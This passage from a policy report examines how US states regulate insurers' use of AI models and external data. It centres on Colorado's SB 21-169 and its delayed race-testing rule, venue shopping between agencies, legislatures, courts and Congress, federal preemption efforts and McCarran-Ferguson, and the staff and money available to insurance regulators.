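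On June 10, 2026, the Division extended the waiver to auto and health insurers and removed its end date, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver now lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts testing rules for that type. Auto and health insurers could therefore leave testing out of their first compliance reports three weeks later, and life insurers could leave it out of the reports due on December 1, 2026, unless the Division adopted a new rule first. Nearly five years after Polis signed the statute, no insurer had to report to the Division, by any common measure, whether its models treated racial groups differently.

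Outsiders can learn very little from the 2026 filings, which are confidential. The law lets the Division publish only totals or data that doesn't identify companies. The Division can see which insurers use outside data and which officers have attested to compliance, and it can demand a company's inventory and records. Insurers still need a program capable of finding racial discrimination, and some may run tests voluntarily. But an officer can sign the report without a test result that the Division could compare with another company's.

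Colorado's legislators decided that results by race matter, but the Division of Insurance has yet to decide how large a disparity is too large. Critics of delegation worry about this outcome.

### Colorado's two routes on the six tests

Colorado's legislature took a different approach in 2024 with SB 24-205, a general AI act that lawmakers replaced before it took effect. The two laws are useful to compare because the same state passed them under the same governor.

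| Test | SB 21-169 with Regulation 10-1-1 | SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | In force for life insurers since 2023, with fines, orders and loss of license available | Fines of up to $20,000 per violation on paper, but never in force |
| Reach | Life, auto and health insurers; vendors only through the insurers they supply | Developers and users of AI in eight fields; insurers counted as complying if the 2021 law covered them |
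| Detection of harm | Inventories and signed reports in force; race testing on hold | Yearly impact assessments, which never began |
| Correction | Insurers must fix what the Division's tests find, but there are no tests yet | Individuals could have corrected wrong data and, where feasible, appealed to a person |
| Speed of revision | Extension to two more lines in under nine months; no testing rule 32 months after the draft | One special session to delay it and another year's bill to replace it |
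| Durability | Still in force after five years | Replaced two years after it passed |

The insurance law is more binding and more durable than the general act. It has made companies document the models and data they use, which the general act never did. The general act applied more widely and would have done more for individuals if it had survived.

The delegated law may have survived partly because it was weak. Insurers had less reason to seek its repeal while its most demanding part was on hold. A firm testing rule would better show whether the law can last, because it would force some companies to drop profitable models. The general act also had many more opponents and no single regulator that companies already knew.

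The two laws also differ in their use of deadlines. SB 26-189, which replaces the general act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general's office had published interim draft rules for it by October 6, 2026, five months after it passed. The fixed date seems to have hurried the rules along while leaving companies little time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, that final rules would appear shortly before companies had to follow them, and asked for at least twelve months to prepare.

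A statute could avoid both problems by setting one deadline for the regulator to finish its rules and a later one for companies to comply. In SB 21-169, legislators could have added a fallback, such as having the draft test take effect automatically if the Division had adopted nothing by the end of 2024. Insurers would then have had a reason to help finish a better test.

### Whether other states should copy it

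Regulators debated a national version of this arrangement in 2025. Under an NAIC model law, each legislature would enact the duty and its insurance department would enforce it. The NAIC's working group on AI asked whether existing law was sufficient and received 33 comment letters. According to the minutes of its September 29 meeting, its chair at the time, Pennsylvania commissioner Michael Humphreys, described possibilities including a model law that might require insurers to disclose what AI and data they used, or one that might cover only health insurance. Some commenters preferred to persuade more states to adopt the existing bulletin.

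Iowa's Doug Ommen called a model law premature, but he did not oppose legislation in principle. He thought regulators should first use the bulletin and the new examination questions to "better understand what it is that [insurers are] doing" (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). North Dakota's representative, Colton Schulz, wanted an analysis of what a law could add to the bulletin.

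Conway feared that others would fill the gap. He considered disclosure "a logical first step", in the words of the minutes, but wanted the group to do more. Peter Kochenburger, the consumer representative, replied that people could always call any AI rule premature, because the technology keeps changing.

Kochenburger's point is strong when a delay has no end date. Ommen could have answered it by saying what the group needed to learn and by when. Instead, the group agreed to survey its members about disclosure, and Conway was still urging other commissioners to support a model law in August 2026.

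Colorado's experience supports parts of both positions. It shows that a department with a clear statute can impose binding duties on insurers' AI and extend them to new lines fairly quickly. But it has not produced the knowledge Ommen wanted, because the filings are private and there is no common test. It also cannot show that the approach reduces discrimination. No one outside the companies has measured Colorado's approval gaps, and a drop in them might come from a national insurer changing its models everywhere.

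Other states may not share Colorado's politics either. Its legislature, governor and commissioner broadly agreed at the start. If a commissioner opposes the law, delegation might produce a weak regulation or none. Colorado's agreement may not last, since Polis leaves office in January 2027. Connecticut may provide a second case if it adopts the testing proposal that Rodriguez reported in December 2026.

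The evidence from Colorado is probably still recoverable. Under the 2023 draft, insurers would have to analyze every application since they first used outside data. If companies have kept those records, testing under a rule adopted in 2027 could show how approval rates for each group changed after the 2023 regulation. Testing the same insurers' applicants in a state without such a law would show whether the change was specific to Colorado.

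## How disputes move between agencies, legislatures, courts and Congress

Colorado's insurance commissioner, Michael Conway, had reason to fear that others would fill any gap regulators left. A dispute over an insurer's model can go to an insurance department, a legislature, a court or Congress. Groups that lose in one often try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. Insurers, commissioners and customers did this for two decades over credit scores, and almost everyone with a stake in AI is doing it now.

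### Why the losing side looks for a new venue

The idea goes back to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people it draws in. He developed the point in his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960), which opens with a 1943 scuffle between a soldier and a policeman in a Harlem hotel that grew into a riot as word spread. Bystanders matter because they rarely join both sides in equal numbers, so the losing side has a reason to widen a quarrel that the winning side prefers to keep private.

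Denise Walker's dispute with her life insurer involves only the two of them. If she complained to the insurance department, it would be the only new party, and it works confidentially. A bill in the legislature would draw in reporters, doctors, lobbyists and other refused applicants.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones extended the argument from crowds to institutions in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991). An industry and the officials who oversee it can keep an arrangement that suits the industry for decades, as long as most people see the subject as technical or beneficial and leave it to specialists. But the specialists seldom control every institution with authority over the subject, so critics can take a less favorable account of the industry to a court or committee outside the arrangement. If that body accepts the account, the publicity brings in other institutions, and policy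 may change very quickly.

Baumgartner and Jones's main case in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) was civilian nuclear power. They recalled that Americans in 1955 expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later thought it dangerous. To find out how this happened, they followed the subject through each venue separately, classifying magazine article titles as favorable or unfavorable to the industry and counting congressional hearings by tone and committee.

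Press coverage of nuclear power turned critical from the late 1960s, and congressional hearings then became more frequent and spread to committees with no ties to the industry. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished its joint committee on atomic energy. American utilities placed the era's last orders for new plants in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. This sequence fits the theory better than an explanation based on that accident alone. But construction costs were also rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly, so the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of venues.

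### How deliberately groups choose

In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (2003), Sarah Pralle doubted that groups compare every venue and pick the best, as the word "shopping" implies they do. Her case study covered environmental groups that opposed logging in Canada. They took their campaign abroad and succeeded, but they had not planned every step in advance. Short-term constraints pushed them toward some venues, and they learned about others as they went. They also came to see the problem differently, as one that foreign buyers of Canadian wood could influence rather than a provincial dispute over land.

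Thomas Holyoke, Heath Brown and Jeffrey Henig saw more strategy in their study of charter school advocates, *Shopping in the Political Arena* (2012). These advocates can lobby state officials, local officials or both. Choosing strategically is easier for them than in Pralle's case because they deal with the same few institutions every year and know who is sympathetic.

*Policy Change and Venue Choices* (2014), by Aaron Ley and Edward Weber, compares two neighboring states where new groups of residents with little money or experience objected to smoke from farmers burning grass fields. In Washington, the state's environmental agency phased out most of the burning in the late 1990s. In Idaho, the legislature sided with the farmers and in 2003 protected them from lawsuits, but the residents won in a federal appeals court in 2007. Ley and Weber's later article, *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*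 (2015), describes how groups choosing where to take a dispute revise their plans after each attempt instead of following a fixed strategy.

*Shopping or Specialization?* (2015), by Anne Buffardi, Robert Pekkanen and Steven Rathgeb Smith, examines which venues nonprofit organizations target and considers specialization as a rival explanation to venue shopping. A housing charity whose staff know the city council, and whose grants come from the city, may keep going to city hall even when the state legislature would be more receptive, because switching means hiring people who know the legislature's rules and building new relationships.

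These studies cover schools, forests, smoke and charities, so they may not apply to a national insurer. Still, they suggest that the ability to switch venues depends on resources. A trade association with lobbyists in most state capitals and lawyers on retainer can try another venue at little extra cost, and a consumer group with one insurance specialist probably can't follow. Insurers may also focus on insurance departments, since their compliance staff deal with them every week.

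### Two decades of dispute over credit scores

Auto and home insurers began to use credit-based insurance scores widely in the 1990s to predict claims from a person's borrowing and payment history. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that the scores did predict auto claims, and that Black and Hispanic drivers were overrepresented among the lowest scores. The dispute was therefore about whether an insurer may use a variable that predicts losses but disadvantages some groups more than others, a question that many AI models also raise.

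Legislators acted first as a national body. In November 2002, NCOIL adopted its *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance*, which allows the scores and limits how insurers use them:

- An insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit information.
- The score may not use income, address, ethnic group, religion or marital status, among other traits.
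- The insurer must tell applicants that it uses credit information, and must give the main reasons when that information counts against them.
- If a customer's credit report turns out to be wrong, the insurer must recalculate the price within 30 days of hearing about it and refund any overpayment, for up to a year.

Insurers generally supported the act, and more than two dozen states passed laws based on it. A statute that limits a practice also confirms that the practice is legal. The act would not have helped Walker, because it covers personal lines such as auto and home insurance and gives existing customers, not refused applicants, the right to a recalculated price.

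Michigan's commissioner, Linda Watters, tried to go further without the legislature. In 2005, under Governor Jennifer Granholm, who had backed a ban, she adopted rules forbidding insurers to use the scores in personal insurance. The industry's state association and several insurers sued. A trial court blocked the rules that year, and an appeals court overturned that order in 2008. In *Insurance Institute of Michigan v. Commissioner* (2010), the Michigan Supreme Court sided with the insurers because the insurance code passed by the legislature allowed price differences that matched differences in expected losses, and the commissioner could not use a rule to prohibit a practice the code permitted.

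Washington's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, ran into the same obstacle. A 2002 state law let insurers use credit history with restrictions. In 2021 Kreidler asked legislators to ban the practice, but Senate Bill 5010 failed. That March he issued an emergency rule instead, arguing that federal pandemic relief had distorted credit reports. The relief law required lenders to report many borrowers as current even if they had stopped paying, so Kreidler considered the scores temporarily unreliable.

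The rule's immediate effect on prices made it unpopular with many customers. For example, an insurer that needs an average of $850 per driver might charge $700 to the half with good scores and $1,000 to the other half. Without the scores, everyone pays $850. The second group then pays 15 percent less, but the first group pays 21 percent more despite having done nothing to cause the increase.

Industry groups sued, and a state judge struck down the emergency rule in October 2021 on procedural grounds. Kreidler adopted a longer-lasting version through the ordinary process in February 2022. That August the same court struck it down too, because the legislature had specifically authorized insurers to use credit history. Kreidler then turned to disclosure and in 2024 adopted a rule requiring insurers to explain premium increases to customers who ask.

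Some customers sued insurers in federal court, which they could do only because Congress had given them a right to sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that an insurer's duty to give notice under the Act could apply to a first quote as well as to a later increase. The customers still lost, because one insurer had charged its customer no more than it would have without the credit report, and the other had misread an unclear law without being reckless.

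Both commissioners acted against a practice that legislators had already allowed, and both lost. This is an important limit on departments' power to govern AI under existing law. In most states no statute specifically permits insurers to use AI in underwriting, so a department that penalized Walker's insurer for a false eviction record would not face the Michigan problem. But if the department objected to an AI model for car insurance because it relied heavily on credit history, the insurer could cite the state's version of the NCOIL act.

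### Who favors which venue for AI

Insurers have changed sides since 2002. They supported NCOIL's act on credit scores and went to court when commissioners tried to go beyond the statutes. In 2025 they opposed NCOIL's draft act on AI, arguing that the laws insurance departments already enforced were enough. They can defend the change on the merits, since credit scoring is a single practice that a statute can describe and "AI" covers hundreds of tools. A simpler possible explanation is that the 2002 act let insurers use credit scores within limits, while the 2025 draft would only have given them a new duty.

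Technology companies prefer Congress, because one federal rule could replace many state ones. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, leads their case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's economist estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 by overriding state AI laws. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

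That count explains why the industry wants to move these disputes out of the states, where it has to fight each bill separately. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in committee in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it. Schattschneider expected losers to seek a larger audience. A fight in Congress is much more visible than one in Hartford, but the technology companies are seeking fewer decision-makers.

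Doctors have done well in state legislatures and have little reason to take their disputes elsewhere. Privacy and consumer groups also defend state authority, but mainly because they expect federal rules to be weak. A federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further would probably satisfy many of these groups.

Insurance regulators also choose venues. They oppose federal limits on state AI rules as a threat to the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the 1945 law that leaves insurance to the states. But in January 2026 they welcomed a bill in Congress, the McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act, that would abolish the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, according to the NAIC's *'McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act' Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026). State legislators and commissioners argue over which of them should lead, but both want to keep Congress out. After the president's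 December 2025 order on state AI laws, the NAIC expressed "deep concern" and NCOIL was "greatly disturbed", according to *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland on JD Supra.

Parts of the insurance industry also disagree with the technology companies. In June 2025 the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents asked senators to reject a ban on state AI rules, arguing in *Let States Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that state regulators could respond quickly to new risks. Agents know their state insurance departments, and a federal ban would have left them unsure which rules still applied.

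### Washington tries to override the states

Since 2025, Congress and the president have made five main attempts to limit state AI laws or prepare to do so. By early December 2026, none had overridden a state AI law.

| Date | Federal move | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99–1, on July 1, 2025 |
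| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 against "onerous" state AI laws | In force, but it directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | A recommendation to Congress |
| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement on AI accuracy and state law | A proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | Not passed; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting the clause on state law |

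The Senate's first version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. In June 2025 the NAIC wrote to the Senate that the moratorium could cover ordinary spreadsheet calculations and interfere with regulators' checks on premiums, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported. After its defeat, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, told the NAIC's AI working group that regulators had been a strong voice in persuading Congress, according to the NAIC's minutes. That is plausible, but the 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium means that senators had many reasons, and insurance may not have been a prominent one.

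President Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous within 90 days, and it barred states with laws on that list from receiving some leftover broadband money. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), a July 2026 presentation for state legislators, explained that federal power to override state law has to come from Congress, so the order itself overrides nothing. The Commerce Department had still not published its list, which was due on March 11.

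Colorado's 2024 AI act was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In June, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to take states to court or withhold money. The Justice Department had by then joined xAI's suit against Colorado but had not started one of its own. The threat to withhold broadband money was also vague. About $21 billion remained in the broadband program in September 2026, and the agency in charge said it would not issue more guidance on the leftover money right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

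States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Levy reported, though many were narrower than earlier attempts. The narrowing can't be attributed mainly to the president, because governors had already vetoed or derailed several broad bills they thought were too hard on the industry.

**The FTC's theory.** The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a proposed statement, it suggests that an AI company could deceive consumers by altering its system's output for undisclosed ideological reasons. The commission considers a state law that pushes companies to do this "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation (FTC (2026)), and it gave Colorado's act as an example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy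 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every such federal move since the December order.

Even if a court accepted the theory, it would apply poorly to insurance. An insurer that drops a court-records score after finding racial disparities hasn't lied to its customers. The commission would have to show that a state required deception, but insurance departments mostly ask for records, tests and explanations.

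On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred state laws aimed at the development of AI models but not laws on their use (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). The ban would have lasted three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

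The FRONTIER Act, the formal bill, is narrower. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest AI companies build. It would bar states from adding duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill would leave in place state laws on companies and people that use AI.

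An insurer that reviews claims with a purchased model counts as a user. Maryland could still collect its quarterly counts of denials involving AI, and Colorado could still demand a life insurer's list of models. The laws at risk are frontier safety laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this version has better prospects there than a broad ban. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Under a floor, states could also keep adding stricter rules, which is much of what technology companies object to now, so the companies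 might prefer no federal law to this one.

### How well McCarran-Ferguson shields insurance rules

A future Congress could still pass a broad moratorium, and the Justice Department can already sue. Insurance laws have better defenses than general AI laws against both, because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The NAIC explained how in a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders (NAIC (2025)). A court would ask three questions:

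1. Did the state enact its law to regulate the business of insurance?
2. Does the federal law leave insurance unmentioned, so that it does not "specifically relate" to it?
3. Would the federal law invalidate, impair or supersede the state law?

If the answer is yes each time, the state law prevails over the federal one, which lawyers call reverse preemption. A moratorium on "state AI laws" in general would therefore probably leave Colorado's rules for insurers in place but override a Colorado law on tenant-screening models. The NAIC still asked Congress for an explicit exemption for insurance, because without one, insurers and regulators would not know which rules applied until the courts decided.

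| Ground for challenging a state law | General AI law | Insurance law |
|---|---|---|
| A federal statute conflicts with it | The federal statute prevails | The state law survives unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance |
| It burdens interstate commerce too heavily | A court weighs the burden against the local benefits | The challenge fails if the law regulates the business of insurance |
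| It denies people equal protection | Open to challenge | Open to challenge |

The second row comes from *Western & Southern Life v. State Board of Equalization* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had removed all Commerce Clause limits on the states' power to regulate and tax the business of insurance. The president's order lists interference with interstate commerce as a ground on which the task force is to sue, but that ground largely does not apply to insurance laws.

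The shield covers only the business of insurance, not everything insurers do. Eversheds Sutherland's analysis uses the test from *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), which has three criteria: whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether it is confined to the insurance industry. Underwriting and pricing easily meet the test. Marketing, fraud detection and data processing might not, so a state rule on AI that flags suspicious claims could be less secure than a rule on AI that rejects applicants.

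That may be too pessimistic. *Pireno* was an antitrust case, and in *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) the Supreme Court read the part of the act that protects state laws more broadly than the part on antitrust. Fraud detection also affects whether customers receive the payments their policies promise, and those payments are central to insurance under almost any test. A state would have a weaker argument for protecting a rule about AI that insurers use to hire staff.

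Congress can also override state insurance law, despite the McCarran-Ferguson Act, by passing a statute that specifically relates to insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute letting banks sell insurance met this test and overrode a Florida law. A moratorium that listed insurance among the decisions it covered might also meet the test, even in a bill mostly about other industries. The Act protects state law less in health insurance, which Congress has regulated directly for decades. Under *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), federal law also applies to insurers when it adds to state regulation without frustrating it.

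These rules favor the departments' practice of relying on older insurance statutes. An unfair trade practices act for insurers is plainly a law to regulate insurance, whatever technology the insurer uses. Legislators who want the same protection for a new AI rule would do better to put it in the insurance code than in a general AI act. But McCarran-Ferguson doesn't protect a commissioner who oversteps state law. It would not have protected the Michigan or Washington rules on credit scores, because the conflict in both cases was with the state's own legislature.

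Equal protection challenges are the most serious threat to rules like Colorado's. McCarran-Ferguson limits how acts of Congress affect state insurance law, but it does not exempt that law from the Constitution. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's reasons for taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily than local ones, even though McCarran-Ferguson lets states tax insurance. In the xAI case, the Justice Department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes pushes companies to use race and sex when they build their models. Sullivan & Cromwell warned that insurance rules with similar language could face similar suits, and noted that courts are still working out the law.

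Colorado's draft testing rule for life insurers would be an obvious target for a legal challenge, since it requires them to estimate each applicant's race. The Division of Insurance could reply that an insurer would use race only to check its model afterward, and would then apply the same corrected model to everyone. A challenger would answer that dropping a score because of the test means changing decisions because of race. Testing whether the score predicts deaths within each racial group would strengthen the Division's case, because the insurer would then be dropping a score that didn't measure risk.

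## Staff, money and technical skill

Colorado's testing rule for life insurers would be easier to defend in court if it checked whether a score predicts deaths within each racial group. That check requires staff who can run it and recognize when it has been done badly. Insurance departments employ more of these staff than legislatures do, and the departments can see insurers' records. But a few large departments have most of the specialists, and legislatures control much of the money that could pay for more.

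### What it takes to find a fault

The life insurer that refused Denise Walker because of another woman's eviction relied on a program that had attached a court record to the wrong person. An actuary could compare the deaths the insurer's model predicts with the deaths in its records and judge whether the extra risk justifies a refusal, but that comparison might show no problem. Finding the error takes someone who can read the matching code. If the program compares only names and birth years, it will regularly confuse people, however good the model that scores the records.

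A statistician would know how many refusals to check. Suppose 3 percent of an insurer's refusals rest on somebody else's record. Examiners who check 50 refusals at random have a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of finding at least one of these, and a 99 percent chance if they check 150. At half an hour per file, the larger sample takes 75 hours, about two weeks of one examiner's time. A department that thinks to look for this kind of fault can therefore find it with little staff time. Detecting racial disparities takes much more data.

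The examiners also need a lawyer to tell them whether the fault breaks a statute and whether they can demand the vendor's code. Even with all four specialists, they can miss a fault that lies between systems. At a June 2026 meeting of the NAIC working group on AI, consumer representative Eric Ellsworth described a "nobody home" problem, in which business units and vendors each handle a part and no one knows enough about the whole to help the customer. In Walker's case, the vendor might own the matching program, the underwriters the model, and customer service the letter.

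### What insurance departments have

At the end of 2020, US insurance departments employed 10,857 people, about 6 percent fewer than in 2012, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021). Only 259 of them, or 2.4 percent, were actuaries, and 108 of those worked in New York, California and Texas.

| Department, end of 2020 | Staff | Actuaries | Market conduct examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
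| Texas | 1,451 | 30 | 8 |
| California | 1,417 | 39 | 30.5 |
| New York | 742 | 39 | 27 |
| Wisconsin | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Colorado | 102 | 6 | 4 |
| District of Columbia | 81 | 5 | 0 |
| Wyoming | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Nineteen states listed no actuary for property and casualty insurance, and 13 of those listed none for life and health either. Four of the 13 (Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin) later joined the NAIC's 12-state pilot of AI examination questions.

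The counts of zero actuaries probably exaggerate the shortage. Virginia listed seven supervisors in its actuarial unit, some of whom may be actuaries, and departments can use contractors or borrow staff from other agencies. Delaware, which listed no actuary, had 107 employees and 131 contract or borrowed staff. What the other employees do also matters. Nationally, antifraud staff outnumbered the whole actuarial category. The survey had no category for data scientists, and more than 40 percent of the staff in Texas fell under "all other".

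These figures are six years old, but departments may not have grown much since. The New Hampshire Insurance Department had 85 employees in 2020 and 88 full-time and 2 part-time posts in fiscal 2025, according to its *The 174th Annual Report* (2025). It now has a data analytics division, so a small department can specialize without adding many staff.

Budgets are uneven too. California's for fiscal 2022 was the largest, $79.6 million above New York's, the second largest. Some departments also get a much higher share of their revenue from fees and penalties than others, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Report Shows Where Insurance Departments' Money Goes* (2019). The departments together planned to spend almost $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022. That was about 6 cents for every dollar of the $29 billion they had collected from the insurance industry in 2020, much of it in taxes. Legislators could pay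 for more examiners by giving the departments more of that money.

### Pooled and hired expertise

State insurance departments can ask the NAIC's specialists to review insurers' rate models. The specialists look for weaknesses, such as variables with little statistical support, and suggest questions for the company. The state still decides whether to approve the rate. In its proposed 2027 budget, the NAIC planned to invest in technology, data, regulatory expertise and services for its members.

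This help is most useful to a state like Wyoming, which gets a specialist's review of a model without hiring a specialist. Its main limit is that it covers only the models insurers file. A life insurer doesn't ordinarily file the model it uses to refuse applicants, so no reviewer would have seen the one used to refuse Walker.

Examiners can also share what they find. Version 5.0 of the AI questions lets a company refer to an answer it has already given another state, which the department may accept if it is still current. Sharing matters most when insurers use the same vendor. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a supplier, although one weakness there could affect many companies. If Walker's eviction record came from a data broker that serves 30 insurers, one state could find the fault and alert the others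 if its confidentiality rules allowed it.

The District of Columbia's department instead hired an auditor. In 2022, under Commissioner Karima Woods, it began working with O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to study unintentional racial bias in private auto insurance. The department had the authority to ask insurers for customer records, which the firm knew how to analyze. They planned to estimate drivers' race with BIFSG, the method in Colorado's draft rule, and compare what insurers charged each group.

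An auditor needs claims records as well as prices to judge whether premiums are biased, and only a body with authority over insurers can readily get both. Suppose Black drivers paid $1,500 a year on average and White drivers $1,200. If insurers paid out $900 a year per Black driver and $720 per White driver, they spent 60 cents of each premium dollar on claims for both groups, and the price difference matched the difference in cost. If they paid out only $750 per Black driver and still $720 per White driver, they spent 50 cents of each premium dollar on Black drivers' claims and overcharged them by comparison.

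Hiring an auditor suits a small department because it needs the skill for only a few months. But the department still has to judge the auditor's choices, such as how to treat drivers whose estimated race is uncertain, since those choices can change the result. With five actuaries in 2020, the District was better placed to do that than most departments its size. A department also has to decide for itself what gap is acceptable.

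### What the pilot states needed

Insurance departments in the NAIC pilot needed a lot of help even to ask insurers about AI. In June 2026, Coral Manning of Wisconsin reported that the 12 participating states were holding weekly calls and had received several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, with more planned through the summer. At least one state had reached the exhibit on high-risk models, while others had not sent their first question.

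Training examiners after the pilot had begun was a reasonable way to learn, though it could also be a sign that the departments were unprepared. Examiners remember more about model drift when they have an insurer's answer in front of them, and the weekly calls let a state with no actuary hear how California or Pennsylvania interpreted a similar response. It is less clear whether examiners can tell a sound answer from one that is only well written. Insurers describe their own tests in the exhibits, and an examiner who has never built a model may not notice that a company tested its model on the data used to train it.

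At the same June meeting, the working group heard about AI governance from a Deloitte consultant and lawyers from Greenberg Traurig and Eversheds Sutherland. Firms like these also advise insurers. Regulators without enough specialists need outside expertise, and much of it is in the industry they oversee.

### What legislatures have

According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, state legislatures employ roughly 30,000 people in all, nearly three times as many as the insurance departments. But those people work on every subject from highways to schools, and many are clerks, aides to individual members or temporary staff.

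Political scientists compare legislatures by their professionalism, meaning their capacity to do sustained work. The best-known measure, by Peverill Squire, compares a legislature with Congress on members' pay, staff per member and days in session, and averages the three ratios. A legislature that paid a quarter as much, had a tenth as many staff per member and met for 40 percent as many days would score (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.40) ÷ 3, or 0.25. A high score means that members have time and help, but the measure doesn't cover whether anyone on the staff can test an AI model.

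The National Conference of State Legislatures classes Colorado's legislature as a hybrid, between full-time and part-time. It has 100 members, and the state constitution limits its regular session to 120 days a year. Hybrid legislatures averaged about 470 staff in the late 2010s. Texas had the largest insurance department in the country in 2020, but its legislature holds a regular session of 140 days every second year.

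Short sessions limit how carefully anyone can examine a technical bill. Senate Bill 26-189 is a rewrite of Colorado's general AI act. Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan research office, published its first cost estimate for the bill on May 4, 2026, with less than two weeks of the session left. The analysts called the estimate preliminary "due to time constraints". A Senate committee amended the bill the next day, and the analysts published a revised estimate a day later.

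Legislators can make up for some of this by calling witnesses or setting up expert groups. Colorado convened several task forces before the rewrite, according to Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. But experts who testify can only explain models in general, while a department's examiners can open a particular refused applicant's file, where they would find a fault like the one in Walker's case.

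### What three Colorado laws paid for

Colorado's three AI laws came with little money for the duties they created, according to their fiscal notes, which are staff estimates of what a bill will cost the state.

| Law | Main task for the state | Money and posts granted with the bill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 21-169 (2021) | Division of Insurance writes testing rules for insurers' data and models, and investigates complaints | None |
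| SB 24-205 (2024) | Attorney general enforces a duty of care across eight fields | None |
| SB 26-189 (2026) | Attorney general writes rules and enforces notices, explanations and human review | $46,190 and 0.4 of a post, for one year |

Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected the Division to handle the extra work from the 2021 law within its existing budget (*SB 21-169 Final Fiscal Note*, 2021). Outside examiners would check compliance during market conduct examinations, and insurers would pay them directly. That is a sensible way to fund examinations, because the money grows with the number of companies examined, but it doesn't pay anyone to design the test the examiners are supposed to apply.

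The estimate also seems to have taken little account of how hard the work was. In April 2021, when the bill would have required insurers to send the Division disclosures to review, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 21-169 Fiscal Note* (2021) recommended no funding. The final bill required rules for each type of insurance and each practice on testing whether models discriminate, and the figure was still zero. Legislators funded other insurance work that year. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* for SB 21-175, on reviewing prescription drug costs, set aside about $681,000, including money for three new posts at the Division.

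A lack of money doesn't fully explain the missing race test. Insurers and actuaries had serious objections to the 2023 draft, and a rule that makes companies estimate race carries legal risk. But the Division had only six actuaries in 2020, who also had to review rates. Two statisticians assigned to the draft might have dealt with the actuaries' objections much sooner.

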